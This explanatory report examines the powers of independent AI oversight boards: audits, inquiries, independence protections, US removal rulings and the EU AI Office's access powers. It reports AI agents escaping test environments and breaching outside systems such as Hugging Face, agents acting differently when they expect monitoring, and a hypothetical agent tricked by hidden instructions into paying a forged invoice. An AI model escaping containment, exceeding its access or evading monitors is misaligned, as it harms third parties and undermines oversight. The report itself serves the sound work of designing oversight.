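# Powers of independent AI oversight boards: audits, incident inquiries and compliance measurement

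## What an AI oversight board is and what makes agents hard to oversee

An AI oversight board is a public body, outside the companies it checks, with legal powers to audit AI systems, to investigate the harm they cause, or both. Food safety, aviation and banking have had public inspectors for generations. The closest existing example in AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products) and has investigative powers under the EU's AI Act. Some proposed forms of independent oversight involve less than this. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, proposes a review board of experts who audit the development and use of AI against laws and standards, monitor it continuously, and analyse failures and near misses (events that could have caused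 harm but did not). According to the guide, such a board can fail because its members have conflicts of interest or qualified people are hard to find. It can also fail if a company refuses to give it access.

AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction, made the question of legal powers pressing in 2026. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation that year, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the International Bar Association's September news analysis, *Artificial intelligence*. Australia now plans an AI safety regulator in response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website, ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). In Britain, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from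 companies were still enough, in a letter on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, which LaCasse covered in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) for a new federal agency, preferably led by about five members. An earlier inquiry, which began in July 2025 and dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, led the Joint Committee on Human Rights to call for a new UK regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that none had appeared.

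### Audit, inquiry and enforcement

These proposals often conflate three jobs that are fairly distinct in a restaurant kitchen. An audit is a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a finding supported by evidence. For example, a hygiene inspector audits whether a kitchen is in order by measuring the fridge's temperature and comparing it with the legal limit.

An inquiry starts after something goes wrong, and establishes what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. When twelve diners fall ill, investigators trace what they ate and may find that the supplier delivered contaminated oysters. Enforcement settles what the business must do. The local council can impose a fine or close the kitchen until the owner replaces the fridge.

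A kitchen can pass an audit and still give its guests food poisoning a month later without breaking any rule. An inquiry may therefore find nobody to punish and end with advice to a supplier that no inspector had thought to visit.

Proposals differ in how many of these jobs they would give to one body. CSIRO's review board would audit and analyse failures, and someone else would have to act on its findings. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a single regulator to monitor performance, enforce the rules and set policy, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). EU law gives investigation and enforcement to the same authorities but treats them as separate steps. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), officials can demand documents or evaluate a system to find out whether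 something is wrong, and once they have established an infringement, they can require a correction, restrict or withdraw the product, or fine the company.

### Four bodies that resemble an oversight board

A company's own safety committee reviews models and may advise against releasing one. Its members can see more than any outsider because they work with the people who built the system. But the company appoints them, decides what they may look at, and can overrule or dissolve the committee.

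An advisory scientific panel is outside the companies and can warn officials about risks, but the officials decide how to respond. Under the AI Act, a Scientific Panel can send the authorities a "qualified alert" about a risk at EU level. Gardhouse and colleagues list these alerts, along with whistleblower reports and complaints, as ways officials learn of a problem.

Testing institutes are the easiest to mistake for oversight boards because they have technical staff, access to unreleased models and government backing. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has all three, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that it "is not a regulator". In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Voluntary access can still allow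 extensive testing. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026 and had agreements with five leading developers, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

The arrangement is weak because no action is required when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted this, and also that cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. The government does listen to the British institute. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 that companies were using AI to build their next models. He read parts of the letter to MPs the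 following day, but it placed no obligation on any company.

A private auditor is a firm that checks a company under contract. It may do the same work as a board's inspectors, but its right to see anything comes from the contract, and the audited company usually chooses and pays the firm. Auditors have also begun to use AI agents for the checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) highlights cases where the audit firm is independent but its agent is not, because the agent runs on the audited company's computers or uses its passwords. If the auditor's and the company's agents also come from the same family of models, they are likely to miss the same things. A public board that bought the same tools would have the same problems.

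### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software, tools and permissions that let it take actions over many steps with little human direction. A letting agency, for example, might use one to arrange repairs in its flats. The model is the trained part, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, it could only suggest calling a plumber. The software gives the model a goal, then runs it in a loop, carrying out each step the model proposes and feeding back the result, until the job is complete or a limit stops it. The tools in this example are an email account, a web browser and a payment system. The permissions determine which mailbox and websites the agent can use and how much money it can spend.

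For a board, the last two parts matter as much as the first. A model that can only read a calendar may misread it, but the same model with the agency's bank card can spend the agency's money. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act because its heaviest duties depend on a system's intended use or a model's general capability, while an agent's risk depends heavily on its tools, its permissions and where it works.

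Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. The human user sets the goal, and the agent has "solution autonomy", which means it works out how to reach that goal, can change its method as it goes, can use other AI systems as helpers, and deals directly with outside systems. They see no change in who is responsible when an AI system only recommends and a person decides, but they warn that people tend to slide into approving whatever the system suggests.

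Several parties are involved with an agent. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, makes the model or the system. The letting agency's agent has two developers, an AI company that trained the model and a software firm that built the repair product on top of it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product to use, in this case the letting agency. The user is the employee who types "get the boiler in flat 6 working by Friday". The injured third party is someone uninvolved who is harmed, such as the downstairs neighbour whose ceiling comes down after a botched repair. Writers use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues call the software firm a deployer and the letting agency a user, so "deployer liability" can mean the liability of either company.

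### Why ordinary inspection struggles

Reed and colleagues doubt that a regulator can treat an agent like a member of staff, whose employer answers for what they do. An agent is harder to predict than a person because it reaches decisions differently. An agent bought from outside may also accept risks that its buyer would refuse, and the buyer has no easy way of noticing. When asked afterwards why it acted, an agent will give a plausible explanation that may not match the real cause, so interviewing it loses most of its value for an investigator.

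Agents are also hard to inspect because one that is tested today may behave differently tomorrow, even if nobody has changed it. Models usually generate their words partly at random, and each step builds on the one before, so a small early difference between two runs of the same task can lead to very different results. Suppose an inspector gives the repair agent the same blocked drain ten times. Nine times it books the approved plumber. Once it receives the plumber's out-of-office reply, searches the web and hires a stranger. A single test would probably have shown nothing wrong. Even with a hundred test runs, there is more than a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that appears on average in one run out of a hundred.

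Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case that comes close. Anthropic set its model Claude to run a small office vending business. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The customers and setting had changed, so the case illustrates the problem of testing an agent in one place and deploying it in another more than it illustrates chance. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not. This is a harder problem for an inspector than randomness, because repeating the test does not solve it.

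Agents also act on other people's systems within seconds. Suppose a manager asks the repair agent to clear a backlog and goes to lunch. Within a minute, the agent has cancelled thirty appointments and rebooked them through four contractors' websites, logging in to one with a password from an old email. When the manager returns, the harm and much of the evidence are on computers that the letting agency does not own, and a board with powers over only the letting agency could not examine them.

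Fast automated systems have traded shares for decades, but they connect to exchanges that their owners selected, while an agent with a web browser can end up in systems that nobody listed in advance. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk. This is a little overstated, since a good inquiry can still prevent the next case, but they are right that no board can step in during an action that lasts seconds. Whatever stops such an action must already be running inside the company. The International Bar Association describes one example, a tool Anthropic has built that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. A board can check whether a company has such a tool and whether it works.

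It is also harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose the repair agent pays a forged invoice for £1,900 out of a landlord's account. The AI company knew that its model sometimes trusts instructions hidden in documents, and mentioned this deep in a technical manual. The software firm added the payment tool. The letting agency had raised the spending limit from £200 to £2,000 to save time, and a fourth firm's invoice scanner had failed to pass on a warning. Each of the four can blame the others with some justification. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the business at the end of such a chain may not know the risks: suppliers keep knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons, suppliers may be unaware of the risk, or the risk arises only when the parts are combined. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of tools, like the invoice scanner here, often fall outside the AI Act's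 main categories.

There is disagreement over who should be responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. It wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent it. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the regulated business primarily responsible but give developers and intermediaries a share of responsibility based on their knowledge and control. Under either approach, a board needs to be able to follow a case from one company to the next.

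Finally, an agent can keep changing after it is inspected. Suppose a board examines the repair agent in March and finds it in order. In April the AI company replaces the model with a newer version, in May the software firm lets the agent send messages to tenants, and in June the letting agency rewrites its instructions. These changes are all ordinary, but the March finding no longer describes the system in use. Even without an update, an agent's behaviour can shift as it accumulates interactions. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift", a term they take from other researchers.

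The AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such a report can be accurate when filed and still miss what matters most later. They would prefer continuing visibility into how agents behave in use. By contrast, California and New York tie their heaviest duties to the developer rather than to a particular model or system, so the duties still apply after an update. But they apply only to large developers, so they may not cover a highly capable agent from a small firm.

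## Independence from companies and from government

An oversight board needs independence from both AI companies and the government. It must be able to criticise a company without risking its own budget or its members' careers, and to reach findings the government dislikes without its members losing their posts. A board can have one kind of independence without the other. If the finance ministry provides all its funding, companies have no financial hold over the board, but a minister who dislikes a report can cut next year's grant.

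A case from June 2026 shows why independence from government matters too. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), officials pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but did not publish the order or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities. The officials may have been right, but no independent body had examined the evidence, so outsiders had to rely on what the two parties said.

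Formal independence consists of the protections in a board's founding law, such as how long members serve and who can dismiss them. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) defines independence in practice as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians or regard for their preferences. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) also considers independence from regulated companies, for example by looking at how often people move between the agency and the industry.

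### Seven protections and how they fail

A minister who chooses every member of a board can fill it with allies. Sharing the appointments between government and parliament makes this harder, but the parties may then trade seats with each other or leave seats empty when they disagree.

Fixed terms let members outlast the government that appointed them, but a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Hanretty and Koop found that when governments wanted to change an agency's direction, they most often did it by declining to reappoint the head. The chairman of Portugal's competition authority lost his post this way after quarrelling with ministers over his aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. Giving members a single long term avoids this problem because they have no reappointment to seek.

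Limits on removal typically allow dismissal for misconduct or neglect, but not for an unwelcome decision. They do little against less direct pressure. Clear dismissals are rare because most agency heads resign before anyone has to fire them. The head of Denmark's environment agency left two years after a new government took office, believing that the government wanted to deprive environmental work of funding.

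Whoever can withhold an oversight board's funding has power over it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recommend that all participating AI labs contribute to a pool, so that no lab directly pays the people who examine it. They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron, signed its accounts and collapsed along with it. Pooling works less well when an industry has only a few large companies, because losing one contributor can remove much of the budget.

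A board also needs to choose its own cases. If only a minister can refer cases to it, the board is unlikely to examine an AI system that embarrasses the minister's department. Politicians may also demand inquiries that the evidence does not justify. When the British government declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, some observers thought it was because he had refused such demands. A board that sets its own agenda can still waste this freedom by picking easy cases.

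The right to publish stops a government or company from suppressing a finding. Exceptions for trade secrets or national security can defeat this right, since they may start narrow and grow until they cover the most important information. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record and publish every limit on their access, so that outsiders can see if the exceptions grow.

Limits on board members moving to and from industry are meant to stop them from going easy on a future employer. The usual limit is a cooling-off period, during which a former member may not work for a company the board oversees. Strict limits are hard to apply in AI because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, the people who can do the work have often worked for an AI lab or later will. A long ban could leave the board with nobody qualified, so Rosenbacke and colleagues aim to reduce the dependence on industry and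 make it more visible.

Even a well-protected board may choose not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Whether legal protection changes behaviour

Political scientists have tried to measure how much independence these protections provide. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The score is the average of five parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each part is based on specific provisions. For example, a six-to-eight-year term for the head scores 0.8, and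 a rule letting the appointer dismiss the head at will scores 0. The average regulator scored 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly.

Electricity and telecoms regulators scored about twice as high for independence, on average, as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi explains this partly by investors' fears. A company that has built an expensive network cannot easily leave if a later government changes the rules, so governments reassure it by putting an independent agency in charge of them. An AI oversight board probably has more in common with a food safety agency, which governments have had less reason to make independent.

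Gilardi left open whether formal independence matters in practice. Hanretty and Koop tested this on 87 agencies in the same 17 countries. Political pressure is hard to observe directly, so they used the careers of 321 agency heads as a stand-in. They calculated how often a change of government led to a new agency head within six months, and how quickly heads turned over in general. Greece's financial regulator, for example, changed its head after one of five changes of government, when the winners of the 2004 election replaced the entire board.

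They compared these figures with each agency's legal protections, weighted using a method from Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, a study of 175 agencies worldwide. Heads with stronger legal protection had more secure jobs, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between agencies) in formal independence went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more independence in practice. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect.

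This result is somewhat fragile. The link with formal independence narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. Job security is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a head who does whatever ministers want may keep the job for decades, though Hanretty and Koop found little sign of this among the 26 heads who had served twelve years or more. Their data also cannot show whether an agency was independent of the companies it regulated.

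Gilardi and Maggetti compare a smaller set of 16 regulators, using broader measures that include contacts with politicians and partisan appointments. Regulators with more independence in law tended to have more in practice, but the link was so weak that chance could explain it. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a modest effect, so the two studies are compatible.

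A good statute is still worth having, mainly because legislators can change a statute much more easily than a country's respect for law. But a board's independence will depend mostly on other things. A new AI board would also start at a disadvantage, because older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians in practice, according to Gilardi and Maggetti.

### Three existing bodies

The US Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and private-sector experts to study major cyber attacks. It was created under an executive order and relied on companies to cooperate because it had no subpoena power. Despite having little formal independence, it was willing to criticise a powerful company. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, it called the breach preventable and criticised the company's security culture. But the board had no legal protection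 from a new administration, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating the hacking of US telecoms companies.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which protects the office against pressure from, for example, a French minister who wants leniency for a French company. The office has much less protection from the Commission itself, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. A case against an American developer could complicate those negotiations.

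The Scientific Panel can send alerts to the AI Office, and the AI Act requires its experts to be independent of AI companies. However, the experts cannot compel a company to give them access. If they need a developer's documents, they have to ask the Commission to request them. They could therefore have little evidence on which to base their judgement, even if that judgement is fully independent.

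### Protected commissioners in the United States

For decades, Congress protected many US regulators by allowing the president to remove them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld her dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling ended the protection for FTC commissioners and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection.

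Whether the ruling applies to an agency depends on what the agency does. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, so in the majority's view the president must be free to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, judges them in-house, or sues them in court. A federal AI commission with similar powers, like the one Cass Sunstein proposed, would very likely fall under the same rule, which would let a new president replace its members on the first day.

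Congress might also give an AI commission sweeping powers, expecting it to be independent, only for a court to remove that independence and leave the powers under the president's control. In earlier cases of this kind, the Supreme Court struck down the protection from removal but left the agency in place.

Congress might still be able to protect members of a board from removal if the board investigated AI incidents and reported to Congress. The Supreme Court did not rule on bodies whose powers are only investigative and informative, and it accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. It is unclear how far such a board could go in forcing companies to hand over evidence, because the majority treated the FTC's investigations of businesses as part of the agency's executive work.

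The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept its special position. On the same day, the justices ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in office while she contests her dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). They relied partly on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, and an AI board has no such tradition.

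The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other options. The Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present before a board acts, as it does for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Congress can also require a supermajority, so that at least one minority-party member has to agree. These rules make a board harder for the president to steer, but they make it slower and may prevent it from acting at all. A president could exploit the attendance rule by firing members and not replacing them.

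### The democratic objection

The ruling rests on American constitutional law and does not bind other countries. But the worry behind it applies to independent boards everywhere. The argument goes like this:

1. A board that can order an AI company to change or withdraw a product exercises public power.
2. In a democracy, whoever exercises public power must answer to the voters.
3. Board members answer to the voters only if someone the voters elected can remove them.
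4. An independent board's members have protection against such removal.
5. Therefore, an independent board lacks democratic legitimacy.

The Supreme Court added that protection from the president does not take politics out of an agency, and often just gives Congress more influence over it. FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Slaughter's response that presidents can now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". That is a real drawback of political control, but it does not answer the argument about legitimacy.

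The more direct objections are to the third premise, since a board can answer to the voters in other ways. For example, it can report to the legislature, which can question the board's members in public and change the law if dissatisfied. Gilardi scores any duty to report to parliament as a loss of independence. But Hanretty and Koop dropped this item from their measure because it did not fit the pattern of the other items, which suggests that a board can report to parliament and still have strong protections in other respects.

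A company that thinks a board has exceeded its powers can seek judicial review, in which a court can overturn the board's decision. This keeps the board within the law, although judges mostly examine whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was wise.

Published reasons help courts, the legislature and the public follow what a board is doing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trap in which governments need experts to deal with complex technology, but the experts' work is then hard for anyone else to oversee. American law has responded by requiring more and more records and reasons. A recent change to a single air pollution limit took three years and a 200-page explanation. An AI board that took this long would be explaining decisions about models that their developers had already replaced.

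A sunset clause ends a board's mandate on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This lets elected politicians decide periodically whether the board should exist, without giving them a say in individual cases. The drawback is that companies know when to lobby, and the board may become timid as the date approaches.

These replies are fairly convincing for a board that checks companies against norms set by parliament and publishes its findings. They are weaker for a board that writes its own norms and imposes penalties, because unelected people then decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Gilardi argues that independent agencies are acceptable only if they produce good results, because they weaken democracy. According to Gilardi, nobody knew in 2005 whether they did produce good results.

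### A body with no coercive power

An October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues avoids the objection by dropping its first premise. It would have everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A small independent body would judge the answers, but it could not fine anyone, inspect a model or stop a release.

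To pass, an answer needs a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It also needs a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation, or a statement that it has done neither. An answer that said only "we take oversight very seriously" would fail. The body would publish its judgement with reasons and print the lab's response unchanged beside it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges who give a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound. The council cannot stop a bill, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so publicly.

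The body would have five to seven members, none from an organisation it judges. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This would protect members from labs and ministers, but not from colleagues who dislike a dissenter. Labs and investors would fund the body through a pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%, so at least five would have to sign up before it could open. One willing lab could not start the body alone, though it could publish its own answers. If no lab or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve.

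The main weakness is that the body could read only what organisations chose to tell it, so it would struggle to detect a confident false answer, though it could spot an evasive one. Its judgements would also achieve little unless investors, insurers and customers acted on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for this kind of decision review, expect many of the answers to be fluent and impossible to check. They present the scheme as a first step and accept that a law will be needed for companies unwilling to take part.

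## Powers to see documents, models, logs and premises

An oversight board can assess only the material it has access to. In May 2026, EU officials could examine the newest AI models only if the companies agreed. The American broadcaster KFGO reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed.

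Access powers let a board inspect a company without an invitation. They range from asking for documents to the more intrusive step of visiting the company's premises. A board might use them to find out why the letting agency's repair agent paid a forged invoice for £1,900.

### The access ladder

The most basic power is to request documents. The board might ask for the AI company's technical manual, the software firm's test results and the emails in which the letting agency raised the spending limit. Documents can show what people knew and decided, which testing the agent can't reveal. But the companies wrote them, and the board has to know enough to ask for the right ones.

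Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down. An engineer might recall that the team discussed a warning about hidden instructions and dropped it to meet a deadline. But people forget things and protect their employers, so the board needs records to check their answers against.

At the next level of access, inspectors query the model or agent themselves. For example, they could send an agent fifty forged invoices and count how many it pays. This shows behaviour directly, but only in situations the inspectors think to test, and an agent that detects a test may behave better than usual.

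The next level is access to the model's internals, including its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Inspectors can use these internals to study which parts of an invoice influenced the decision to pay. They can also retrain a copy of the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. But methods for interpreting the weights are still immature, and the weights contain nothing about the agency's £2,000 spending limit.

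Access to the hosting infrastructure, the computers that run the model, lets inspectors check whether they tested the same model that customers use and whether a supposedly sealed test environment has a route to the internet. Finding such a route shows that an agent could have reached the internet, but not necessarily that it did.

Logs of real use fill that gap. A board reading them might find that the repair agent had already paid six other forged invoices without anyone noticing. But logs can't help with events that nobody recorded, and they may be full of other people's private messages.

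The strongest power lets officials inspect a company's premises unannounced and copy files before anyone can alter them. It is most useful when the board suspects a company of hiding something. It is a poor way to learn how a model behaves, and the files may be in a data centre in another country.

A board does not have to work through the levels of access in order. In the invoice case, it would probably learn more from an hour with the logs than from a month with the model's weights.

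### Why querying alone is not enough

An auditor with "black-box" access can query a model and see its outputs, but can't see how it produces them. "White-box" access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, code and the results of the company's own tests.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* against relying on queries alone. An auditor with black-box access, who can only query the model, has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. With white-box access, the auditor can search much faster by calculating which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards failure. Outside-the-box information, such as the company's own test results, helps an auditor decide where to search. If those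 tests found that the model struggles with scanned documents, the auditor can start there.

Even with full access, an auditor may miss a fault. The argument for better access also dealt mainly with models. For an agent, the outside-the-box information needs to include its tools and permissions. Otherwise, the auditor may examine the model thoroughly without learning that the agent had access to, for example, a bank card.

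### The AI Office's powers over models

The EU has the fullest such powers in AI law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline. It can fine providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

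The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can then request access through an API, a connection that lets software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

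*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can involve. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 lists the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the wording allows more if the evaluation requires it. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. For example, they could pause the repair agent halfway through a task, alter the invoice in its memory and see whether it still pays.

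The Commission can set minimum speeds for the access, and the provider must not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. These rules matter because an inspector needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of a hundred. If each run takes an hour and the provider allows only one at a time, the test takes nearly two weeks.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the officials do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a company could watch the tests and train its model to pass them, and the next evaluation would measure how well the model had learned the test.

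Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to compel interviews with staff or to inspect premises unannounced. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its testing and safeguards, but the company decides whom to send. The regulation also does not list logs of past use, so the AI Office would probably have to request them under Article 91 and could get them only if the company had kept them.

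Staffing is another limit, since employee-level access is of little use without staff who have time to use it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### National authorities' powers over AI systems

The EU treats models differently from the products that companies build on them. National market surveillance authorities, which also check goods such as toys and electrical appliances, supervise most AI systems. EU product law lets them inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and take products apart to see how they work. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act also gives them access to documentation and to the provider's training and testing data.

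Authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have already found that checks based on data and documents are not enough.

National authorities can therefore inspect premises, a power the AI Office lacks for models, but they have less to check. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, a category that covers uses in areas such as education and the courts. The EU has also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. As a result, an inspector at the software firm that sells the repair agent could find few rules to enforce.

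### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that this title was not entirely accurate.

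The requests covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

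OpenAI and Anthropic then received closer questions about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. The companies had also volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

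The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

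The AI Office had thus stayed on the lowest rung with both companies. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves officials relying on the companies' own descriptions. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, called for the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as their computing power and test results.

Requests also work badly for incidents that officials have not heard of. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Bot Mutiny reports that when Commission officials met the Scientific Panel in October, the panel's experts worried that companies might be leaving many incidents unreported.

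### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the company retires the model.

The case against the Commission rests on the text of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

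An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower argument than the Commission's public one. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to have a law about escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them, because the Act applies when a company supplies or uses a product, and an escape is neither.

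Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, offers a more promising route, which depends on what the company's own staff do with an unreleased model. Suppose a developer builds a new model into a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. The argument then goes like this:

1. The Act covers an AI system once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU.
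2. The developer has put the coding assistant into service, because its engineers use it for their daily work.
3. According to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. Therefore, the duties for general-purpose models apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

On this reading, the testing exemption ends when the engineers start using the assistant. A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that it is narrow and does not cover work aimed at improving products.

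However, Recital 97 also exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The developer could argue that this exempts its coding assistant, although the argument is weaker if the assistant helps build products the developer sells. Recitals also do not create duties on their own, though they help courts interpret a law. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

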